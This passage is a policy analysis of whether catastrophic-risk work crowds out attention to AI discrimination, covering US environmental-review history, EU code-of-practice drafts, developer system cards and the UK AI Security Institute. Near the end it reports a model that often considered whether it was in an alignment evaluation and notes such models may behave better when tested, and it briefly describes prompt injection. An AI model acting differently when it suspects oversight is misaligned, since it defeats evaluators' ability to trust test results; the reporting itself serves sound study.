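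The spill supports asking about improbable disasters, but it is weaker support for the 1978 rule. Supertanker accidents were well understood, so the credible-evidence test would also have allowed the question. An analysis would not have put more clean-up equipment in the sound either. As the justices said in the ski resort case, the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency that has properly described a possible disaster is free to run the risk.

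### After Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. The Council then reviewed how the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had applied the environmental law. The regulator had approved the well's exploration plan without a separate assessment, relying on broader studies of the region and on an exemption for activities that it expected to have no significant effect.

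The credible-evidence rule was of little help at that stage because the Council had specified in 1986 that it applied only to full environmental statements, not to the shorter assessments that agencies use to decide whether to write one. Agencies decide on exemptions even earlier. Questions about catastrophe that appear only in the full assessment have no effect on a project that never reaches it, so a screening stage needs its own question about severe harm.

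Tsuda's *Administrative Bulkheads* (2021) argues that the law still gave agencies no coherent instructions about unlikely catastrophes. An agency could drop an effect by judging it either not reasonably foreseeable or not significant, and both judgements were hard to make when the probability was unknown. Tsuda would rather agencies consider how far the damage could spread. They would have to review any effect that could reach beyond one locality, and presume it significant unless they could show otherwise. An AI template could include a similar question about how many people or organisations depend on a system, which an assessor can answer without guessing a probability.

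The credible-evidence rule is now gone too. In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, meant to speed up energy projects, that revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had written its regulations. The Council removed all of the regulations that year and confirmed the removal in 2026. The act remains in force, and agencies follow their own procedures. Because the Council removed the provision on catastrophes together with the rules on ordinary harms, the removal is not evidence that attention to catastrophes had been crowding out attention to ordinary harms.

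### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI template that asked assessors to describe the worst thing a system could do would be open to the Council's first complaint, because assessors can always imagine something worse. They might start with a chatbot giving bad medical advice, then suppose that it gives the advice to a nurse during an emergency, and then that this happens in every hospital that uses it. Drafters can avoid this problem by asking about specific outcomes, such as whether the system could help someone disable a hospital's computers.

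The credible-evidence test also transfers fairly well to AI. That question about hospitals would pass, because evaluators can test a model's hacking ability. Human extinction is a harder case because there is no accepted way to estimate its likelihood. But a company would have to report responsible opposing views, so it could not omit the subject merely because its own experts were unconcerned. The environmental rule also required agencies to obtain essential information when they could afford to. An AI version would need the same duty, because a company that ran no tests might have no evidence to report.

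The comparison is weaker in other respects. The environmental worst case was usually an extreme version of a harm the statement already covered, such as fewer fish, fewer deer or more illness among people near the spraying, so the same specialists could often work on both. An engineered pandemic has little in common with a wrongly refused benefit, so a company might have to split its budget between two teams, and catastrophic-risk questions could divert more attention from present harms than the American experience suggests. The worst-case rule also applied only when important information was missing, in a small share of fewer than 500 projects a year. A question on a general AI template would apply to every system, though most assessors could answer it in a minute.

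The largest difference is the role of the courts. Opponents of spraying could sue over a poor worst-case analysis and stop a whole region's programme, which gave agencies a strong reason to put more work into that section than its usefulness justified. Nobody can sue over a poor analysis under the Berkeley guidance, and officials and peer reviewers are the main check on the Canadian form. If legislators let courts enforce AI assessments, they could reduce the risk of dilution by making the legal consequences for the company as serious for a poor analysis of discrimination as for a poor analysis of catastrophe.

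## Discrimination and catastrophic risks in the European Union's code for general-purpose AI

In the herbicide cases, American courts gave the worst-case part of an assessment more legal force than the rest. The drafters of a European code of practice made a similar distinction in March 2025, when they required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess four severe risks and moved discrimination to an optional list. All the drafts are public, so anyone can check whether the severe risks displaced discrimination.

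### What the code asks, and of whom

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. If such a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its provider, the company that puts it on the market, to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts chaired the groups that drafted it, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

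The chairs call the code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a chronology of the drafting.

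Few companies have to address systemic risk under the Act. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final version of the relevant chapter, applies to providers of these models and not to AI systems. A benefits department that trains its own random forest, or buys a product built on someone else's model, does not have to complete a systemic-risk assessment under the chapter.

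Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. Most of the later argument is about how to reconcile the definition's mention of fundamental rights with its requirement of a link to advanced capabilities.

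ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe how an assessment works under the final code. The provider lists the systemic risks its model might pose and writes scenarios of how each could happen. It estimates how likely and severe each risk is, and decides whether that level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

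### How the list changed

The drafts differ in which risks they required every provider to put through this process. The first three rows of the table come from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The last row is based on accounts by ALLAI and CSET. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

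| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On an optional list |
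| Final text, 10 July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Not compulsory by name, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

The code's third draft moved discrimination to the optional risks, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) say in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that the second draft made it optional, but under that draft signatories "commit to treating" large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft did introduce a separate list of additional risks, including privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material, which may explain the mistake.

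The drafters added no severe risks in March. The four risks that stayed compulsory had all been on the list since November. Automated AI research was a separate item at first, but the drafters merged it into loss of human oversight in December.

The March list mixed catastrophic risks and present harms in both its compulsory and optional parts. Major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, either of which could kill many people, were optional, as was discrimination. The compulsory item on manipulation covered large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as race or disability, and fraud with AI is already common. But discrimination was the only risk on the December compulsory list that became optional in March.

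### What the move meant for a provider

For each of the four compulsory risks, the third draft required a provider to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that it would treat as unacceptable. The drafters made these levels optional for all other risks, citing feedback from stakeholders. A provider had to assess another risk only if it could reasonably foresee that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

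Suppose a developer knows that recruitment firms use its model to rank job applicants. Under the December draft, the developer has to assess whether the model could illegally discriminate against large numbers of people, and define a level of that risk it would not accept. Under the March draft, the developer can reason that older and weaker models also rank applicants unfairly, conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and skip both steps.

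*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group CDT, points out that external assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had selected. The draft did not require them to look for risks the provider had wrongly left out, so they might not have noticed an omission.

Bias kept one compulsory role in the third draft, which listed "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk and required providers to draw on that list when writing their scenarios. A provider might therefore have considered bias as a cause of manipulation, for example, without assessing how it affected job applicants' chances. The Berkeley guidance also treats bias as a route to larger harms, but it adds separate guidance on human rights.

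### The drafters' reasons

In notes to the third draft, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They stressed that some of the risks they removed were serious, but said other laws dealt with those risks better, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation and its laws on digital services and digital markets.

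According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also thought that developers of general-purpose models cannot know all the ways others will use them, so companies further down the supply chain should answer for applications that infringe human rights. This is reasonable for some kinds of discrimination. Whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants fairly depends on the job, the other information the tool uses and what the recruiter does with the ranking, and the model's developer may know none of these.

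But the developer can give the model thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and measure whether the ranking changes. A recruiter who buys access to the finished model can run the same test, at some cost, but usually only the developer can look for the cause in the training data and retrain the model.

The legal reason has support in the text, since the Act's definition includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". But in the second draft, the same drafters said their considerations in choosing the compulsory risks included the link to high-impact capabilities and whether a model provider could meaningfully assess the risk, and discrimination was on their list. The Act's definition did not change in the following three months, so the drafters must have changed how they applied it.

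Their earlier interpretation was consistent with an official explanation of the Act that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished in November 2024. The explanation listed harmful discrimination at scale as an example of a systemic risk, alongside weapons development and loss of control.

### The objections

The complaints began while the draft code still required providers to assess discrimination. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) argues that if providers devoted heavy resources to cyberattacks and weapons, they would have less left for harms that researchers had already documented. CDT Europe expected providers to give priority to the risks named in the code. Cyberattacks and weapons were at the top of that list, although the group saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models made either much more dangerous than existing technology did. Discrimination came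 last, and privacy and sexual abuse imagery were not on the list.

This argument was stronger for small companies and open-source projects, which CDT Europe singled out, than for the companies that the code mainly affects. The first draft assumed that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, and a company that can afford to train one can usually afford a team for each type of harm. The evidence about cyberattacks has also become stronger since 2024, as Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview illustrates. But CDT Europe's evidence about discrimination still stands. It cited studies that found racial and gender bias in hiring, medicine and judgements about people's character.

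CDT Europe also objected to the phrase "large-scale illegal discrimination". A provider could use "large-scale" to justify neglecting discrimination against a small minority. If a model wrongly rejected every applicant from a community of 5,000 people, the number affected would be small compared with a modest error affecting millions. "Illegal" was a problem because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft moved discrimination from last place to fourth of five listed risks but kept both words. CAIDP, an AI policy group, then asked the drafters to recognise "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a systemic risk, but the third draft gave these risks less prominence.

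Those who protested after March objected mainly on legal grounds. The Act's lead negotiators sent a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators argued that risks to human rights can result from large numbers of people using a model, not only from its advanced capabilities. On this reading, a model's capabilities or reach determine only whether its provider has extra duties, and a provider with those duties must assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to rights.

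CDT's critique of the third draft supports this reading by citing recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that introduce the Act, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination in describing systemic risks. That passage is hard to explain under the drafters' interpretation. But the negotiators' interpretation gives the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" little effect once a model has qualified. Although the negotiators know what they meant to agree, a court would have to interpret the text.

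CDT also argued that some discrimination would meet the drafters' own test. It cited research which found that larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If prejudice grows with capability, a provider can't assume that weaker models already pose the same risk.

CDT's longest argument is that other EU laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that only develops a model isn't covered. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require a fundamental rights assessment. Regulators are still working out how data protection law applies to a trained model. CDT adds that the code's third draft required providers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share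 this with the companies building on the model, which would then have to find the bias themselves.

A coalition including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe sent Virkkunen another letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). It objected to how the code treated child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and fundamental rights. Neither kind of image had been on a compulsory list, but the December draft committed signatories to considering such material when they looked for additional risks, and the March draft included it among the risks for "potential consideration".

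Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues compare the draft with the Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, in which the G7 asks developers to address bias, discrimination and privacy. They write that the EU's legislators took recital 110 almost entirely from that code. Caroli, one of the three, helped write the Act as a parliamentary staff member, so she knows its origins well but also had a stake in how the drafters interpreted it. The comparison bears on the dispute about dilution because the Hiroshima code covers both weapons and discrimination. A developer that signed it could then have found that the EU, despite its much stricter AI law, asked for less on discrimination.

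### What the final text restored

The July text kept the four compulsory risks, now called "specified" systemic risks, and changed how a provider looks for others. According to ALLAI, the provider has to compile a list of potential systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must write scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies. Gilbert + Tobin say the provider decides which risks are systemic by weighing factors such as whether the risk increases with the model's capabilities and reach, how fast the harm could happen and whether it could be reversed.

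The developer of the model that ranks job applicants must therefore now include fundamental rights in its initial search for risks. After considering discrimination, it could still decide that the risk isn't systemic, a choice it doesn't have for weapons or cyberattacks. Discrimination regained some legal weight in July, but less than it had in December 2024.

Some of the factors, such as speed, also fit catastrophes better than discrimination. A cyberattack can do its damage within hours, whereas a biased ranking may harm one applicant at a time for years. Reach, however, supports treating discrimination as a systemic risk, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect applicants at thousands of companies. A provider that gave reach as much weight as speed would have good reason to call discrimination systemic.

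WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomes the code's broader approach to systemic risk, but the human rights group remains concerned that the Commission put private interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protections. The final version still requires assessment of four specific systemic risks, so Torchio and Goodger go too far in writing that it does not distinguish between systemic risks. They want more on rights, and recommend that the Commission add discrimination to the code's list when it reviews the text, which it plans to do by 2027.

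### Whether deployers' assessments fill the gap

The drafters expected other parts of the AI Act to deal with discrimination. The most relevant is Article 27, which requires some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment of certain high-risk systems before first using them. The assessment must set out whom the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what the deployer will do if that happens. This is much closer to the Canadian questionnaire than anything in the code.

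For the uses it covers, Article 27 assigns the questions to the right organisation. Unlike an AI company in another country, a public employment office knows who its clients are and what happens to those whom a system ranks last, can check the results by age or disability, and can change how its staff use the ranking.

However, as CDT explains, Article 27 applies only to public authorities and the small minority of private organisations that provide certain services. The public employment office would have to assess its recruitment tool, but a supermarket chain using the same tool to hire cashiers would not. If a company uses a general-purpose model for something the Act does not class as high-risk, nobody has to do a fundamental rights impact assessment.

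The company that builds the recruitment tool must manage risks to fundamental rights, but CDT notes that this duty covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by giving users adequate information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the tool may not remove it.

Separate assessments by deployers can also miss the correlated bias that the Berkeley team described. If 500 public bodies each assess a tool built on the same model, each may find only a few wrongly rejected applicants and consider the problem minor. Only someone who saw all 500 results, or tested the model itself, would discover that the tools were rejecting the same people.

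The timetable creates another gap, because the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and Article 27 was due to follow a year later. Article 27 is one of the duties for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, as Orrick reported. The code's drafters therefore relied on an assessment that will start more than two years after the code did. They couldn't have known this in March 2025, but the delay makes the final text's requirement to consider fundamental rights more important.

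### What pushed discrimination off the list

Discrimination lost legal weight in March 2025, while four severe risks kept theirs. This would be dilution only if the severe risks caused the loss, and the drafting history contains little evidence that they did. The drafters did not add a severe risk when they removed discrimination, nor did they write that providers lacked time for both. Dropping loss of control from the list would not have kept discrimination on it, because under the drafters' reading of the Act, discrimination would still not have counted as a risk specific to advanced capabilities.

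Other changes in the third draft also reduced the work required on catastrophic risks. The drafters dropped requirements to re-evaluate models every six months and to monitor them after retirement. They no longer asked providers to define levels of risk on a common scale, and they required providers to publish their safety documents only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. These cuts fit a general effort to lighten the code better than an effort to make room for catastrophic risks.

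There is some direct evidence of such an effort. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that at a workshop for civil society in March 2025, one participant argued for asking less of AI companies so that Europe would not lose out on new technology. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker. The coalition's letter to Virkkunen quotes an explanation that the change would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by following safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign.

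Torchio and Goodger describe outside pressure on the code. Companies repeatedly indicated they might not sign, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had enjoyed privileged access to the Commission, including dedicated workshops. The US government also tried to influence the code, but the news report that Torchio and Goodger cite for this dates from April 2025, after the third draft had appeared. Privileged access also isn't evidence of what the companies asked for. They might have objected mostly to the copyright rules, which were just as contentious.

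Catastrophic risks play an indirect role in the argument from existing company frameworks. According to the coalition, most of these frameworks did not meaningfully address human rights, and Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. If the drafters used the frameworks as a model for what a company could reasonably do, the companies' earlier choice to concentrate on severe risks helped determine what the law required. Addressing discrimination would have looked like an extra burden because companies had no process for it. This would be a kind of dilution, although it would also depend on a wish to make compliance easy.

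The drafters' stated reason for removing discrimination from the list was a narrow reading of the Act, which has some basis in the Act's wording. That doesn't explain why they adopted this reading in March after putting discrimination on the list in December. Pressure for a lighter code is the most plausible explanation for the timing, but the evidence is circumstantial. The 336 responses to the second draft could help settle this. If companies asked for the removal because discrimination was difficult or expensive to assess, that would support the industry-pressure explanation. If safety groups or companies asked for it so that providers could concentrate on weapons and loss of control, the case that catastrophic risks diluted attention to discrimination would be much stronger.

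The final text is also evidence about why fundamental rights had been demoted. After the protests, the drafters brought these rights back into the search for systemic risks and kept all four severe risks compulsory. They evidently believed that a provider could consider both, and that the Act allowed the code to require it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office gave companies that signed the code a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025, and said it would treat those companies more leniently in later proceedings and fines. That period ended in August 2026. WITNESS notes that models already on the market when the rules took effect have a two-year grace period, so providers have until August 2027 to make them comply.

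Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the restored wording protects attention to discrimination. The most informative case would be the AI Office challenging a provider's decision that discrimination was not a systemic risk. Providers explain such decisions in reports to the office, but the public sees only summaries. A summary may show that a provider considered and dismissed discrimination, but an outsider would struggle to judge whether the reasons were good or whether the office had questioned them. A fine for poor security or a late incident report would show that the office was active, but not how it treats fundamental rights.

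## What AI developers and government testing bodies choose to examine

In 2025, civil society groups objecting to the EU's draft code complained that most AI companies' safety frameworks did little about human rights. Outsiders can partly check what companies do in practice, because many developers publish a system card or similar report on their tests with each new model. The leading companies' reports now routinely cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A UK government institute tests for the same risks. If this testing displaces work on present harms, coverage of bias should have fallen as the testing grew.

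### Scoring 186 reports from developers

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this coverage. The researchers listed models from public indexes and leaderboards, then searched the developers' websites for technical papers, system cards, blog posts and press releases, which yielded 186 sets of release documents. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly evaluations by outsiders.

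They scored each source on seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, such as a warning that the model may be biased, 2 for a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 for an evaluation that readers could properly understand. Two people independently assigned 390 of the scores and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

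Two-thirds of the developers' release reports contained no evaluation of bias, and half contained no evaluation of sensitive content. Developers' reports had an average score of 0.77 across all topics, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. That gap exaggerates the difference in diligence because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. A paper on bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report was included regardless of what it covered.

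The table gives average scores for developers' release reports in selected quarters.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

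Bias scores fell sharply in 2024, then rose above their 2023 level in the last quarter. Some of this change probably reflects which companies released models each quarter. Google's reports averaged 2.0 for bias, while reports from the Chinese company Alibaba averaged zero. A quarter with one model from each company would average 1.0, and a quarter with one Google model and four Alibaba models would average 0.4, even if neither company had changed its practices.

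Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. They saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. This is better evidence that some companies now publish less about bias.

The study doesn't establish that catastrophic-risk testing was the cause. The team left out joint reports with the UK institute and with the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research because those reports covered subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. The study therefore has no measure of catastrophic-risk testing to compare with the bias scores.

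### What developers said about the decline

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in autumn 2025. One interviewee from a company said bias gets reasonable consideration but is "not a priority right now", and "it's something we downplay" given the political climate. Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

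Other interviewees said that bias is hard to measure because it depends on context. The study includes many bias evaluations, although one interviewee said there were none, but a developer may not know which of them are relevant to the products that customers will build. Sensitive content is easier to define and test. The same interviewee thought that companies concentrate on toxic output because it fits how they already manage reputational risk, and because bias and unequal performance threaten their image less.

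None of the interviewees quoted in the findings blamed catastrophic-risk testing, but one from a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff. Dilution of effort would show up as this kind of shortage. If a manager moved a bias researcher to biosecurity, the remaining team might say only that it was short of people.

The decline in environmental reporting is harder to explain by a lack of staff. A developer already knows which chips it used and for how long, and publishing those details was enough to score 1. Since this takes little time, developers more likely withheld these details to protect their reputation or commercial secrets.

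Secrecy could also affect the bias scores, because the study measured what companies published, not what they tested. Some results appear late, such as OpenAI's fairness evaluation of GPT-3.5, which it released about 18 months after the model itself. A company may also keep a poor result private for fear of bad publicity or a discrimination lawsuit.

However, companies do publish alarming results about weapons. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has promised to publish its findings on catastrophic risks and has a compliance framework for laws on advanced AI, including California's transparency act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

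One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, legal requirements strongly influence which subjects companies test. A rule that makes weapons tests compulsory but leaves discrimination tests to the company's judgement, as the EU code does, could widen the gap in reporting even at a company with plenty of staff.

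### Ten bias tests out of 20, then out of 50

Suppose a company runs 20 tests on a new model, and 10 of them concern bias. Two years later it runs 50, and 10 still concern bias. Someone who measured only the share of tests that concern bias would report a steep decline, from 50% to 20%, even though the company runs as many bias tests as before.

The number of tests can mislead in the opposite direction. If the company had 20 weeks of staff time for the original 20 tests and divided it equally among them, bias got ten weeks. If it still has 20 weeks for all 50 tests, bias gets four, and each bias test is probably less thorough. If the company expanded its team to provide 50 weeks, bias still gets ten. Measuring dilution of effort therefore requires figures for staff time, which companies rarely publish.

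Present harms can get less attention when their share of a report falls, even if the amount of work on them stays the same. An official with one afternoon to read a system card might read about bias if it fills half of a short report, but never reach it in a long one. Hiring more testers would not fix this, because the attention is lost among readers.

### Space and tests in Anthropic's system cards

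Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The table shows the approximate length of some of its parts.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---:|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Cyberattacks and cyber safeguards | 14 |
| Autonomy and the risk of catastrophic misalignment | 12 |
| Bias and integrity | 7 |
| General alignment assessment | 49 |
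| Model welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The three severe-risk subjects at the top of the table fill 42 pages, six times as many as bias and integrity. But the card also has 27 pages on the model's possible welfare and 40 on its general abilities. If subjects compete for space, these two could also take it from bias and integrity.

The share also depends on which documents the reader counts. Bias and integrity take up 14% of the combined pages on bias, integrity and the three severe risks. Anthropic also publishes a separate report on catastrophic risks, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 65 pages on misalignment alone. Adding those pages reduces the share for bias and integrity to about 6%, although the number of bias tests stays the same.

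An earlier Anthropic card, from mid-2026, allows a rough comparison with the September one. Both have the same three tests under the bias heading, which take up six pages in the earlier card and seven in the later one. The material before the safeguards chapter, which includes the weapons and cyber tests, grew from 34 pages to 58. The cards cover different models, so the extra pages may partly reflect new abilities that needed testing. Still, the pattern looks like that of the invented company, whose ten bias tests stayed in place while the total grew.

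Only one of the three tests covers discrimination; the other two cover political even-handedness and elections. The discrimination test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, dates from 2021 and covers attributes such as age, race, gender and disability. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names, to test whether the model answers correctly when the evidence contradicts the stereotype.

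Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and its predecessor Mythos 5 answered 99.9%. On the versions with clues, they scored 89.9% and 84.1%, which leaves a little more room for improvement. A test on which successive models score almost perfectly can detect a serious relapse but can't distinguish a good model from a better one. It also doesn't establish whether the model would rank job applicants fairly. That would require something closer to the CV test, which a developer could run by changing only the names.

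Developers do replace easy tests in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models already scored near the maximum on them. It now uses automated attackers to find weaknesses. Anthropic has not replaced the discrimination test in its cards in a similar way. The number of tests has stayed constant, but that test has become less informative as models have improved.

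A severe-risk evaluation can also involve far more work than a benchmark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's November card on an exercise in which 16 participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another 16 on one about rare earths. Most thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Counting this exercise and a set of multiple-choice questions as one test each would hide most of the difference in effort.

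### Why companies might choose dramatic tests

The word "bias" may explain part of the pattern, because material under that heading increasingly covers left and right political leanings rather than discrimination. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its summary how the model did on elections and political prompts, but gives no separate result for demographic bias.

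Abdu and Jacobs argue in a law journal article that measures of AI performance have political foundations even when they sound technical. One of their examples is the Trump administration's executive order against "woke AI". A company that wants to sell to the government has a reason to show that its model treats conservatives and progressives alike, and perhaps to say less about race and gender. That would shift attention from one present harm to another concern about present-day models, for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

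Publicity is another possible reason. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators feel pressure to run dramatic tests of what a model can do, because journalists, company founders and social media users respond to frightening findings. A result about hacking gets more attention than a small change in how a model describes elderly people. This pressure causes dilution only if an evaluator runs the hacking test in place of a bias study it would otherwise have done.

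OpenAI's card shows how the topics a company emphasizes can differ from the topics it covers. It opens with seven points that the company considers most important about the launch, including cyber capabilities, alignment and resistance to manipulation by users, but none is about demographic bias. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the company had important news to put at the top. An opening summary is also weak evidence of how much time the company spent on subjects further down.

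Developers make most of these choices themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that the developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and they sometimes received money from the companies whose models they tested. Researchers could sort the 519 evaluations by subject and date to see whether the number of bias evaluations fell or only their share did. Matching the results to staff records would give them a better idea of how effort was divided.

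### The UK institute drops "safety" from its name

Government testing bodies face less commercial pressure than developers, but ministers can influence what they examine. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to The Independent, then prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted it to explore everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary select committee (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which others were addressing.

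The government gave two accounts of how much was changing. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, and he said in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the name reflects priorities the team had always had. But UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) quotes his department as saying the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks posed by the technology" and not on bias.

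If Kyle's account is right, there was little bias work to displace. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) gives his account some support by describing the institute's original purpose as tackling weapons and loss of control. Sunak's broader description counts against it, as does The Independent's report that the earlier remit included wider effects on society. But a remit only lists permitted subjects, so staff numbers for each team before and after February 2025 would be much better evidence.

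Critics saw the announcement as a real loss. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of the worried critics, Michael Birtwistle of the research body the Ada Lovelace Institute. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing.

The department's wording, the most direct statement of priorities in this case, puts severe risks ahead of bias. But Kyle kept fraud and child sexual abuse in the new remit, and both are happening now. The remit separates crime and national security from discrimination more than it separates catastrophes from present harms.

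Kyle's pairing of bias with freedom of speech also suggests a political motive. A need for more staff on weapons tests would not explain the mention of free speech, which governments and technology companies were arguing about. A few months later, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its framework. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* offers a related explanation, that the British government was turning towards defence, and cites the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

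### What the institute has tested since

The institute's published work since the renaming fits its new description. Reuel and colleagues looked at its joint reports with developers in 2025 and found subjects such as biosecurity. According to Mowshowitz's list of sections, Anthropic's November 2026 card puts the institute's tests in the chapter on alignment, not in the one that covers bias in Anthropic's other recent cards. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

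Kyle says in his statement that his department addresses bias elsewhere, and he names the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government competition for projects that tackle discrimination in AI. If the government moved people and money to these other efforts, the total work on bias could have stayed the same even as the institute's share fell to almost nothing.

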